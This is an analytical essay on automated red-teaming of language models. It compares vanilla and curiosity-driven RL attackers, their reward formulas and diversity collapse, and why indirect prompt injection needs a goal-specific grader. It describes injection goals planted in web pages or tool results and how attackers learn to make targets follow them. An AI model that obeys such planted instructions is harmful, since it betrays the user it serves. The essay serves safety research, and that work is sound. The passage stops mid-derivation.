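# Comparing vanilla RL and curiosity-driven red-teaming when no generic harm grader exists

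## How vanilla and curiosity-driven red-teamers learn from a harm score

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, usually before release, to find inputs that make it misbehave. People have long done this by hand, which is slow and expensive. Since 2022, researchers have also trained language models to write the attacks. Two of the early training methods are now standard baselines for newer ones. Vanilla RL uses reinforcement learning to reward an attacking model for each success and little else. Curiosity-driven RL adds a reward for attacks unlike those the model has already tried.

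Vanilla RL and curiosity-driven red-teaming both grew out of work on offensive and toxic language, where one classifier can score any response for harm. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested their own method on two kinds of attack. They reported that they could not run either baseline on one of them, indirect prompt injection, because they had no such score for it.

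### Attacker, target and grader

An automated red team has three parts: an attacker model that writes inputs, a target model that is under attack, and a grader that decides whether an attack succeeded. The grader can be a trained classifier, a general-purpose language model prompted with a question, or a few lines of code. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), which introduced the RL method, gives two examples: a classifier that predicts whether a reply is offensive, and a Python function that looks for a social security number in it. In each round, the attacker writes an attack x, the target answers with a response y, and the grader turns the result into a number.

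An attack may also have a goal, a particular behaviour it aims to produce in the target, such as explaining how to launder money. "Say something offensive" is hardly specific enough to count, since almost any offensive reply will do. The two baselines were first used with broad aims like this, and their graders did not need information about the goal of each attack.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks the grader counts as successful. Some authors count goals instead of attacks, which can change the figure a lot. In one run from *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker made eight attacks on each of 26 goals. At the same point in the run, its success rate was 50% counting only the first attack on each goal, 53% counting all 208 attacks, and 100% counting goals on which at least one attack worked.

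A grader has two jobs, which are easy to confuse because one classifier often does both. During training, it scores each of the tens of thousands of attacks the attacker writes, and each update uses those scores as rewards to push the attacker towards whatever scored well. At evaluation, it is used to calculate the ASR. The reward can be a probability, and small differences in that probability steer the training, but calculating the ASR requires a cut-off for success. For example, Beutel and colleagues trained their vanilla baseline on the output of OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier of unsafe text, and then counted an attack as successful when the same output exceeded 0.5.

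When the same classifier is used for training and evaluation, a high ASR shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether the attacker found weaknesses in the target or in the grader. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own work and for most of the literature. If the classifier mislabels a type of harmless reply as harmful, an attacker that elicits such replies will be rewarded in training, and the replies will count as successful attacks in the results.

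How much information a grader needs depends on the kind of attack. In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to produce content that the developer's safety policy forbids, such as detailed help with laundering money, and a grader can recognise the failure from the response. In indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads divert it from the user's request. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page on which a third party has planted an instruction to urge daily exercise. If the summary ends with advice to exercise every day, the attack has worked, but a harm classifier would not flag the text.

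He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, distinguish jailbreaks from injections by who controls the input. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary, and the target can refuse. In an injection, the user is innocent and the hostile text arrives alongside data the target needs, so a refusal blocks the attack but also fails the user. They therefore define success separately for each injected task, using a test that returns 1 if the target carried out the task and 0 if not. The ASR is the share of attacked runs that return 1.

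### The vanilla objective

Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. They used another copy of Gopher as the attacker. They fine-tuned a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher as the grader, to predict whether an utterance in a dialogue is offensive.

That grader took the attacker's question as input along with the reply. Perez and colleagues write it r(x, y), and they report poor accuracy from classifiers that ignored the dialogue history. Two years later Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, wrote the score as R(y), a function of the response alone. The difference matters less than it might seem, because neither version takes a goal as input. One standard of harm covers every question and every reply. In Hong and colleagues' notation, vanilla RL trains the attacker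 to

maximise E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

where π is the attacker, y is the target's response to an attack drawn from π, and E is the average over many such draws. The starting model is π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's distribution over texts has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The two groups give different reasons for the penalty. Perez and colleagues added it to keep training from ending in a single high-reward question, while Hong and colleagues describe it as a way to keep the attacks close to natural language.

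Perez and colleagues first sampled half a million questions from Gopher before training it as an attacker. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They fine-tuned the attacker on those successful questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the grader's probability that the reply was offensive. Any output without a question mark received a flat −3. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 earns as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the attacker gains a lot by perfecting an attack that already works.

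They ran the method with three weights on the KL penalty. In the results below, Self-BLEU measures how much the word sequences in one question recur in the others, so a lower score means more varied questions.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no training | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
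| RL, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| RL, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| RL, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At the strongest penalty, the attacker was about as effective and as varied as the human adversaries. At the weakest, it drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Perez and colleagues considered both kinds of setting useful, the varied ones for coverage and the narrow ones for imitating a determined adversary.

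### Why the attacker repeats itself

The reward term doesn't reward variety. The expected score is an average of the scores of individual attacks, weighted by the attacker's probability of producing each one, so it is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring attack. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in reinforcement learning generally, the expected-reward objective itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty needs careful tuning because it only counteracts this pressure.

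How hard the penalty pushes back is a matter of arithmetic. Treat the probability of each attack as a variable, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative of the objective to zero. The solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in this way, is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp( R(x) / β )

with R(x) here the average score of the target's responses to attack x. The best attacker is the starting model with each attack reweighted by its score. Take two attacks that the starting model writes equally often, one with an average score of 0.9 and the other 0.8. With β at 1, the trained attacker writes the better one 1.1 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1 the factor is 2.7, and at 0.01 it is about 22,000. Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001, for which the formula gives a factor with 44 digits. No real training run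 gets to that optimum, but it shows which way a small β pulls.

The same formula implies that two attacks with exactly equal scores keep the proportions they had in the starting model, so at the optimum, narrowing requires some difference in score, however slight. In practice, the training process also pushes toward narrowing, because the attacker learns only from attacks it happens to write. Hong and colleagues name this as a second cause. Nothing in the objective directs the attacker to look for new attacks, so it can remain technically random while reusing a few it knows. They argue that a larger β does not solve the problem, because it ties the attacker to a starting model that may be bad at red teaming.

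Two studies by Chris Tava from November 2026 track this narrowing during training. Both trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters, to attack a smaller model, Phi-4-mini. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals and received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Unlike the attacker of Perez and colleagues, this one had the goal in its prompt. The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attack with the other 15 written for the same goal. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a training weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success that repeats an old attack word for word gets the same weight as a new one.

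Tava measures attack diversity retention using embeddings, which are numerical representations in which similar texts lie close together. The measure is the average distance between attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker, so 1 means no loss of diversity. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), three runs with different random seeds ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while success on the first attempt rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell, reaching 1.66 in one of them after its second update.

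The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction*, looked for the step in training where the narrowing begins. One possible cause was the target, because a target that keeps learning to refuse old attacks might leave fewer that work. Tava compared a run in which the target trained alongside the attacker with a run in which the target stayed fixed. After 12 iterations, retention was 0.891 with the learning target and 0.496 with the fixed one. After 24, the two were nearly equal, at 0.552 and 0.519. A third run, with a learning target and half the attacker's learning rate, retained 0.995 after 12 iterations and 0.705 after 24. The learning target and the lower learning rate delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. The fixed-target run, which narrowed first, is the closest of the three to vanilla RL as Perez and Hong ran it.

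The reward was the remaining explanation. In all 72 updates Tava had kept from the three earlier runs, starting with the first, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. New attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others. By the last iterations of the fixed-target run, 80% to 92% of the attacks opened with the same four words. Tava concludes that the red-teamer shifts toward attacks that consistently work more often, and that rewarding success alone may then amplify this shift.

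This reading is plausible and the records are good, but they show only an association. Each condition had a single run, and the fixed-target and learning-target runs already differed by 0.16 in retention at the second iteration, before their set-ups had diverged. Longer attacks account for part of the measured loss, since adjusting for length raises the three final figures to 0.57, 0.68 and 0.84. Most importantly, Tava never changed the reward to see whether the narrowing would stop. Hong and colleagues had in effect run that experiment in 2024, on much smaller models, by keeping the attacker and the training algorithm the same and changing only the attacker's reward.

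### The curiosity objective

Curiosity, in reinforcement learning, is a name for rewards that favour the unfamiliar. Researchers developed them for games and robotics, where an agent that never explores may never find the reward at all. Hong and colleagues carried the idea over by adding three terms to the vanilla objective:

maximise E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ₁ · log π(x) + λ₂ · B₁(x) + λ₃ · B₂(x) ]

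The first two terms are the harm score and the KL penalty, as before.

The third term is an entropy bonus. −log π(x) is large when the attacker gave the text x a low probability, so the term rewards unlikely choices and makes the attacker more random. It partly offsets the KL penalty because it pulls the attacker towards a uniform distribution over texts and away from the starting model. Hong and colleagues gave it a small weight, λ₁ = 0.01. When they raised the weight to 1, the share of successful attacks dropped considerably.

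B₁ rewards novel wording. It is the negative of the SelfBLEU score, which counts the word sequences of several lengths that x shares with the attacks the attacker has written so far in training, and adds up the results. B₁ therefore falls as the attacker repeats an attack or a pattern of wording.

B₂ rewards novelty of meaning. It is the negative of the cosine similarity between the embedding of x and the embeddings of all earlier attacks, so it can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Hong and colleagues gave both novelty terms a weight of 1 and suggest that this worked best because the terms, like the harm score, lie between 0 and 1. (Their printed formula for B₂ sums the similarities over all earlier attacks, which would soon exceed that range, so the bound makes sense only for an average or something similar.) In experiments where the attacks were meant to look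 like user requests, every method's reward also included a penalty for gibberish, as judged by a separate public classifier.

Only the R(y) term depends on what the target did. The others are functions of the attacker's text and its history, so anyone can compute them for any attack on any task without a grader. Curiosity-driven red-teaming therefore needs the same thing from the grader as vanilla RL does, one number per response. The scale of that number matters more, however, because the harm score now has to be balanced against the novelty terms. Hong and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that the weights need tuning to keep novelty from dominating and that the right values can depend on the model or the task.

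### What Hong and colleagues found

The attacker in all their experiments was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which was very small even at the time. In the first set of experiments, on text continuation, the attacker received the first four words of a film review and added a few more. The target, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, then continued the text. In the second set, the attacker wrote instructions for two models trained to follow them, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B. The grader was a public hate speech classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. It estimated the probability that each response was toxic. They used this probability as the reward and counted an attack as successful if it passed a threshold. They ran every method with three random seeds.

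The four baselines included vanilla RL and a method from Casper and colleagues that rewarded the attacker for drawing varied responses from the target. The other two used no reinforcement learning and only prompted the attacker, one with examples of successful attacks and one without.

Hong and colleagues call the share of toxic responses "quality". They compute it over every attack written during training, 100,000 in the first set of experiments and 40,000 in the second, rather than following the usual practice of sampling from the finished attacker. Successes found early in training therefore raise a method's score, while failed explorations lower it.

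On text continuation, the curiosity-driven attacker matched the other RL methods in quality and clearly beat them in diversity. On instruction following, it beat them in both. Its higher quality there was surprising, because a novelty bonus might be expected to make attacks less successful. The researchers hypothesize that exploration helped because successful attacks were harder to find on these targets. They also attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences to avoid toxic output, and found 196 prompts whose responses a second toxicity classifier marked as toxic, though several of the printed example responses look harmless. Sixteen people tried to do the same by hand for five minutes each, making 100 attempts in total, and found no such prompts.

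Hong and colleagues also tested simpler ways to increase variety in the text continuation task. A heavier KL penalty raised diversity but lowered quality, and no setting matched curiosity on both. Sampling from the attacker at a higher temperature, which makes its word choices more random, also raised diversity, but it remained well below the level curiosity reached. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved diversity as measured by embeddings but did not improve diversity of wording, while the SelfBLEU reward alone improved both. Hong and colleagues conclude that adding randomness works less well than keeping track of what the attacker has already tried, and their ablations support this, at least for GPT-2 attacking GPT-2.

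### The diversity score needs the grader too

It would be natural to suppose that the grader affects only one axis of these comparisons. Success needs a judgement about the target's response, whereas diversity looks like a property of the attacks. In Hong and colleagues' evaluation that is not so. For each threshold τ they first select the attacks that passed,

X(τ) = { x : R(y) ≥ τ }

and compute diversity only within that set. They draw 100 random subsets of 100 attacks each from X(τ), measure SelfBLEU and embedding distance inside each subset, and average.

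The filter is needed because random strings are extremely diverse, and an attacker should get no credit for variety among failures. Against GPT2-alpaca, vanilla RL scored high on embedding diversity, but Hong and colleagues discount that result because only a limited number of its attacks passed the stricter thresholds. Because of the filter, however, changing the grader changes both axes at once. If a classifier wrongly passes a few odd responses, the odd attacks that produced them enter X(τ) and probably raise the measured diversity. Without R, X(τ) is undefined, so diversity can't be measured this way at all.

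Other authors measure diversity over all attacks, successful or not, which can give a very different result. In Tava's records, which give a sense of the ordinary gap, the average distance among successful attacks was between 70% and 93% of the distance among all valid ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. When they ran the curiosity method against Llama-2-7b-chat, its attacks had an average embedding distance of 0.85, higher than the 0.68 of their own method, but none of them succeeded. By Hong and colleagues' definition, the set of successful attacks would be empty and the attacker would have no diversity score.

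### Where the novelty bonus fails

Instead of maximising a reward, Lee and colleagues used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which trains a model to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack with half the reward should then appear half as often rather than disappear. Their reward multiplies a toxicity term by the likelihood of the attack under the starting model. This has the same form as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective given above, with the logarithm of the toxicity probability in place of the probability itself. The vanilla objective therefore allows for a spread of attacks in theory, but the RL algorithms people use to optimise it tend to concentrate probability on the attacks that score highest under it.

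Experiments by Lee and colleagues support this. REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm trained on the vanilla objective, settled on a single prompt. It scored 98% against Gemma-2b-it, the small safety-tuned Google model it had trained on. It scored 91% against one of ten other models and zero against the other nine, roughly as expected when the whole test set is one prompt that either works or fails.

The curiosity method had a different problem, as its success depended on the target. It found successful attacks on GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7B, which had little safety training, though they were less varied than the GFlowNet's. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it struck a moderate balance between success and variety, but on Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat it produced no prompt with a toxicity score above 0.2. A likely explanation is that almost every prompt scores near zero against a well-defended target, so only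 the novelty terms still vary and the attacker learns to produce new prompts rather than harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a sparse reward signal caused a similar drop in their own method, which reached only 12% on Gemma-2b-it. They raised this to 85% by adding a second stage, in which they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on the high-scoring attacks from the first.

Beutel and colleagues also ran both baselines on jailbreaking, where the Moderation API could supply the harm score. The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. Vanilla RL succeeded 96% of the time with a diversity of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for an untrained attacker that almost never succeeded. The curiosity method raised diversity to 0.08 and averaged 69% success, with an error bar of 42 points over three training runs. They add that its attacks looked fairly uniform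 to the human eye, despite the higher diversity score.

Novelty terms measure distance between texts, which an attacker can increase without changing its method of attack. He et al. examined this in two recent RL attackers for prompt injection that have their own diversity terms. They used a language model to extract the strategy behind each successful attack, collected the strategies in a dictionary during training, and measured how well the dictionary covered attacks from an unrelated source. On a scale from 0 to 1, one attacker's coverage levelled off early at about 0.20 on one target and 0.35 on the other, and the second attacker's coverage stagnated or fell. An attacker rewarded for new strategies reached roughly 0.60 and 0.77 on the same targets. The measure relies on a language model's judgement at two points, but its results agree with what Beutel et al. saw by eye.

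Diversity terms can also make training fail. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term slightly reduced one attacker's success on familiar goals but improved its success on unfamiliar ones and made its attacks more varied. Adding the same term to the configuration that had worked best without it made training collapse completely, and the paper has no explanation for the collapse.

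The curiosity baseline has a mixed record even where a generic grader exists, and the grader may be part of the reason. Hong and colleagues counted 196 successes against Llama-2-7b-chat, using a toxicity classifier trained on a dataset of hate speech. Lee and colleagues attacked the same model with the same method and an attacker of about the same size, but scored the responses with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and found no successes. Their set-ups may have differed in other ways, so the change of classifier may not explain the whole gap.

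## The case that the comparison cannot be run on indirect prompt injection

Beutel and colleagues rule out both baselines for prompt injection in one sentence, saying that no generic reward could grade every example. They explain elsewhere in the paper that a response that is correct for one user's request may be inappropriate for another's, and that attackers' goals are too diverse for a single grader to cover.

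### Why one score cannot cover every injection

In the earlier example, the assistant urges daily exercise because of an instruction in a web page. The same reply would have been reasonable advice if the user had asked how to sleep better. A generic grader R(y) receives only the reply, so it has to give both cases the same score and will be wrong about one of them. A larger grader or more training data would not help, because the grader's input doesn't show which case produced the reply.

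The same difficulty arises when the user's request stays fixed but the attacker's goal changes. A reply that urges exercise is a success for an attacker with that goal, but a failure for one who wanted the assistant to tell the user they have won a car. A grader that ignores the goal must reward that reply for both attackers or for neither. If it rewards both, an attacker can abandon the harder goals and plant whatever instruction the target follows most readily.

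Jailbreaking mostly avoids this problem because a policy violation is usually a violation whoever asked for it. Beutel and colleagues' injection goals share no such feature. They include linking to a website, displaying an image, repeating a phrase, naming the capital of Australia and answering like a pirate. A harm classifier would flag none of these. Beutel and colleagues chose them deliberately because they consider a model that follows a planted instruction to be misbehaving, whatever the instruction. Restricting the goals to harmful ones would only partly solve the problem, because sending a file to an outside address can be a legitimate task or a theft, depending on who asked for it.

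Researchers who build prompt injection detectors have found the same dependence on context. *AlignSentinel* (2026) criticises earlier detectors for treating any instruction in a web page or tool result as malicious. It separates instructions meant to override the intended task from instructions consistent with it, so the same sentence can be an attack under one request and harmless under another. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) receives the user's task, the untrusted text and the model's response, and one of its rules exempts instructions that the task requires. These systems detect injections rather than score whether an attack reached its goal, but they need the user's task for the same reason a grader would.

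Later RL work on prompt injection also supports the premise, though it shows that such attackers can be trained. *PISmith* (2026) rewards an attacker when the response fulfils a particular injected task, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) computes rewards specific to each environment.

The argument is conclusive only against graders that are given the response alone. The grader that Perez and colleagues used was also given the attack, and Beutel and colleagues include the attack in their general definition of a judge. A planted instruction usually states the attacker's goal, so a grader given that instruction could in principle check whether the response complied. But the attacker writes the instruction. If it is rewarded for compliance with anything it plants, it could ask for something trivial, such as a polite answer, and succeed every time. The goal therefore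 has to come from a source the attacker cannot edit, and the baselines' original objectives do not include such a goal.

### What the two objectives become without a harm score

If there is no R(y), the simplest substitute is a constant c, the same score for every response. The vanilla objective then becomes

maximise c − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For any positive β, the best attacker is therefore π₀, the model that training started from. The formula for the optimal attacker gives the same answer, because it multiplies every attack's probability by the same factor, exp(c/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

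The result also follows from the rule that attacks with equal scores keep their starting proportions, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves for any value of β. Under a constant reward, the rule applies to every pair of attacks. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. A constant reward carries no evidence, so the belief does not change. Removing the KL penalty would not help, since every possible attacker would then score exactly c and the objective would give no basis for choosing among them.

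Perez and colleagues would also have lost the fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning, since without a grader there are no successful questions to fine-tune on. Training would begin and end with an ordinary language model prompted to write attacks. Beutel and colleagues did test such a model on prompt injection, under the name of one-shot prompting, so a vanilla run with a constant reward would have added almost nothing to their results. (Their version of vanilla RL also carries a length penalty, so it would have drifted towards shorter attacks.)

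The curiosity objective has more left in it. Without R(y), it is

maximise E[ −β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ₁ · log π(x) + N(x) ]

where N(x) = λ₂ · B₁(x) + λ₃ · B₂(x) is the total novelty reward. Novelty depends on what the attacker has written before, so N changes throughout training. At any one moment, though, N can be treated as fixed, and the same method as before gives the optimum:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(β / (β + λ₁)) · exp( N(x) / (β + λ₁) )

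With the weights that Hong and colleagues used, β = 0.001 and λ₁ = 0.01, the exponent on π₀ is 1/11, so the starting model has little influence on what the curiosity-driven attacker writes. If two texts are equally novel and the starting model is a million times more likely to write one of them, the attacker would write that one only about 3.5 times as often as the other. Novelty has much more influence. If the starting model finds two texts equally likely and one has a novelty reward 0.1 higher, the attacker would write that one almost 9,000 times as often.

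This optimum also keeps moving. Once the attacker has written a batch of novel texts, they join the history and stop being novel, so the attacker must then write something different. Hong and colleagues' gibberish penalty could still keep the texts readable, because it doesn't depend on the target's response either. But no remaining reward term distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. The attacker would find successful attacks only by chance, and would then move away from them as quickly as from failures. The result might resemble Lee and colleagues' curiosity runs against Llama-2-7b-chat, which produced varied attacks but no successes.

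The baselines could still be run with a harm classifier, even though it fits the task badly. Its scores on harmless replies would be low but would vary a little, and with a β as small as 0.001, even slight differences affect what the attacker learns. The attacker would therefore learn to plant text that raises the replies' harm scores slightly, which is a different task from making an assistant link to a website. Beutel and colleagues saw something similar in their jailbreaking experiment, where vanilla RL trained on the moderation score alone achieved its assigned goals 0% of the time.

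If "generic reward" means a score based only on the response, they were right that neither baseline could usefully run on prompt injection. Their own method would fail in the same way if its success score were constant.

### How Beutel and colleagues built a reward for each goal

*Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the method, uses requests for illicit advice as its example. The attacker's reward there combines a moderation model, a rule that checks for the specific advice, and a bonus for diversity. For prompt injection, the reward has no moderation model, and the rule alone has to determine whether an attack succeeded.

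Beutel and colleagues first had GPT-4 Turbo write the goals. They gave it a couple of examples and asked for 200 more that were "fairly random and irrelevant", then repeated this for several types of goal, including phrases to repeat, questions to answer, web domains for links and images, and styles of response. In the general form, each goal consists of an instruction and a criterion. The attacker receives the instruction, which describes what it should make the target do, such as "say you have won a car". The grader receives the criterion, which describes a successful response, in this case "mentions winning a car".

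The attacker's prompt contains the instruction and an example attack that simply states it. These examples rarely work, but they differ from goal to goal, and the method uses that variety later. The attacker writes its own version, the system inserts it into a web page or the result of a function call, and the target then answers the user's request.

To grade the answer, the system turns the criterion into a question, such as "Does this text urge daily exercise?", and puts it to a language model along with the response. This is the rule-based reward, or RBR. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes":

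R_success = R(y; g) = P(yes)

Earlier rule-based rewards applied a general policy, such as a ban on stereotypes, to every response. Beutel and colleagues instead generated a new rule for each example. Because the reward uses a probability, a response that half satisfies the criterion can also earn partial credit, so the attacker can learn before it fully succeeds.

The RBR solves only one of the two problems that Beutel and colleagues describe. It is given the attacker's goal but not the user's request. If a user asked for fitness advice and the goal was to urge daily exercise, a good answer would count as a successful attack. Asking for irrelevant goals keeps such accidental matches rare. Their results suggest that this worked, because one-shot prompting succeeded only 2% of the time on the test set, including any accidental matches. The same grader would be less reliable with goals chosen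 to resemble what users actually ask for.

The second part of the reward measures how close the attack stays to the example in the prompt. The system computes the cosine similarity between their embeddings and passes it through an S-shaped function, which gives 0.5 for a similarity of 0.75 and about 0.92 for identical texts. Because each goal has its own example, an attacker that stays near the examples cannot use the same attack for every goal. The KL penalty in vanilla RL also keeps the attacker close to a starting point, but that point is a single distribution rather than a separate example for each goal.

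Beutel and colleagues found that attacks on different goals could still follow the same pattern. They therefore let the attacker make several attempts at each goal, five during training. After each attempt, it receives a message with the outcome, a warning if the attack was too similar to earlier ones, and a request for a different attack. From the second attempt onwards, a diversity reward replaces the similarity reward:

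R_diversity = 1 − (similarity to the closest earlier attempt)

The curiosity method compares each attack with the whole history of training, which the attacker has no access to. Here the comparison covers only earlier attempts at the same goal in the same sequence, and those attempts are in the attacker's prompt. This attacker can therefore learn a general habit of trying something different, while a curiosity-driven attacker can only move away from its earlier attacks.

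In the full version of the method, the similarity measure tries to ignore the goal and compare only style. The system takes the embeddings of all the example attacks in a training batch and finds the directions in which they vary. It treats these directions as representing the goals, and subtracts each attack's component along them:

φ_style(x) = φ(x) − φ(x)P

where φ(x) is the attack's embedding and P is the projection onto the goal directions. Whatever remains should reflect the tactics of the attack more than its subject. The separation is rough, because the example attacks have styles of their own, and P removes those too. The system then rescales the diversity scores within each batch, so that an attack earns more than half marks only if it is more varied than the batch average.

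There is also a length penalty, because padding an attack with arbitrary text is an easy way to make it look different. The final reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_similarity × R_diversity × R_length

Any term that does not apply is set to a constant. Hong and colleagues instead add their terms, so high novelty can offset failure. Suppose one attack scores 0.5 for success and 0.3 for novelty, and another scores 0.01 and 0.9. With equal weights, the second attack has the higher sum, 0.91 to 0.80, but the first has the higher product, 0.15 to 0.009. Beutel and colleagues report that multiplying was the most effective way to keep the attacker optimizing for every aim. However, a single score near zero brings the whole product near zero and can stall training, so they keep the length term between 0.5 and 1.

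### The prompt injection experiment

As in the jailbreaking experiment, attackers the size of GPT-3.5 attacked GPT-4 Turbo. They could follow instructions but had no safety training, since a safety-trained attacker might refuse the task. Beutel and colleagues paired the generated goals with existing training data that showed a model using web pages and function results to answer users. This gave 4,664 training examples and 1,102 test examples. The attackers trained on injections in web pages and were tested on injections in function results, with goals they had not seen in training. To succeed, they had to generalise to both the new location and the new goals.

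They trained each RL method three times. In the test, every method made ten attempts per goal, including those trained on single attempts. The RBR graded the results, as it had in training. The table gives averages over the ten attempts, with error ranges across the three training runs. Both diversity measures use cosine similarity between embeddings, and higher numbers mean more varied attacks.

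| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no RL | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| RL with RBR and similarity reward | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Multi-step RL | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Multi-step RL with style diversity | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

Training raised attack success from 2% to between 32% and 42%, on a new kind of input and with new goals, while overall diversity barely fell. Some of this gain may come from attackers learning what the RBR accepts, which the untrained model had no chance to do. But a yes/no question about a link or a phrase leaves less room for this than a broad harm score does.

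The evidence for the multi-step method is weaker. Beutel and colleagues write in their NeurIPS abstract that multi-step training increases diversity with only a marginal decrease in effectiveness. In these averages, the plain multi-step attacker was more successful but slightly less diverse than the single-step one, though the error ranges overlap on all three measures. The full method has the highest style diversity of the trained attackers, at 0.62 against 0.56 for single-step RL, but the error range on the single-step figure is 0.15.

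Averaging diversity over attempts hides part of the effect. When Beutel and colleagues plot diversity attempt by attempt, it rises for the multi-step attackers but not for the single-step one. The difference is clearer in their printed examples, where the single-step attacker's tenth attempt at a goal is nearly the same text as its first, while the full method has changed its tone and phrasing by then.

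An attacker that repeats itself ten times can match the others on diversity, apparently because Beutel and colleagues group the attacks by attempt number. The score for the tenth attempt therefore compares attacks with different goals. An attack about winning a car differs from one about the capital of Australia even if both follow the same template. Beutel and colleagues credit their varied goals for the reasonable diversity of every method in the table. The measure thus gives little information about whether an attacker can find several ways to reach the same goal, which is what the multi-step reward was meant to encourage.

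### What the missing baselines cost

In their abstract, Beutel and colleagues write that on both tasks their attacks are "considerably more diverse" than those of past general red-teaming approaches. The prompt injection experiment cannot support this claim. Three of the four methods in the table are versions of their own method. The fourth, one-shot prompting, scores higher than the other three on both measures of diversity. It is also a doubtful substitute for past approaches, because its prompts use goals and example attacks that their system generated.

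A fairer summary is that Beutel and colleagues' attackers were far more successful than one-shot prompting and slightly less diverse. That is a useful result, and they had no earlier method designed for the task to compare with, since by their account theirs was the first automated red-teaming method for indirect prompt injection. One-shot prompting's lead on diversity means little because nearly all of its attacks failed. At a 2% success rate, about 22 of the 1,102 attacks in each round would have worked, compared with about 460 for multi-step RL. Hong and colleagues' measure, which counts only successful attacks, might have reversed the diversity ranking, but Beutel and colleagues did not report diversity that way.

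More importantly, the table cannot show whether prompt injection has the problem that the method is meant to solve. The argument for the similarity and diversity rewards is that RL attackers tend to collapse onto a few attacks. In jailbreaking, one attack can satisfy a generic harm score whatever the stated goal, so an attacker can ignore its goals and repeat itself. An injection attacker graded on its goal cannot earn a reward for the car goal with text that only asks for the capital of Australia, so different goals force at least some differences between attacks. Without the added rewards, an RL attacker might still have reached a diversity of 0.20, or it might have fallen well below that by putting every goal into one fixed template.

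The prompt injection results do not separate the effect of a goal-specific grader from the effect of the rewards added to it. An attacker trained on the RBR alone would have helped to separate them, but Beutel and colleagues ran that ablation only for jailbreaking, with one training run per configuration. For prompt injection, every trained attacker in the table also had the similarity reward.

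## The case that a grader told the goal makes the comparison possible

At least two later groups have trained a prompt injection attacker on a goal-specific grader alone, which Beutel and colleagues did not do. *PISmith* lists such an attacker among its baselines as "Vanilla GRPO". These researchers give the grader the goal, use its score as the reward and report the results, but seldom argue that a comparison is possible.

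### One function with two inputs

The argument behind this practice is short. No function of the response alone can grade every injection, but a function of the response and the goal can. "Did this response do what the goal describes?" is a single question, and one language model can answer it whether the goal is a car prize or the capital of Australia. On this view, Beutel and colleagues lacked R(y) but already had R(y; g), since they graded all 1,102 of their test examples with the same kind of yes/no question. With that score as the reward, the vanilla objective becomes

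maximise E[ R(y; g) − β · KL( π(·|g) ‖ π₀(·|g) ) ]

Here the attacker π reads a goal g before it writes an attack, and the average runs over goals as well as attacks. The earlier calculation of the best attacker now applies to each goal separately:

π*(x|g) ∝ π₀(x|g) · exp( R(x; g) / β )

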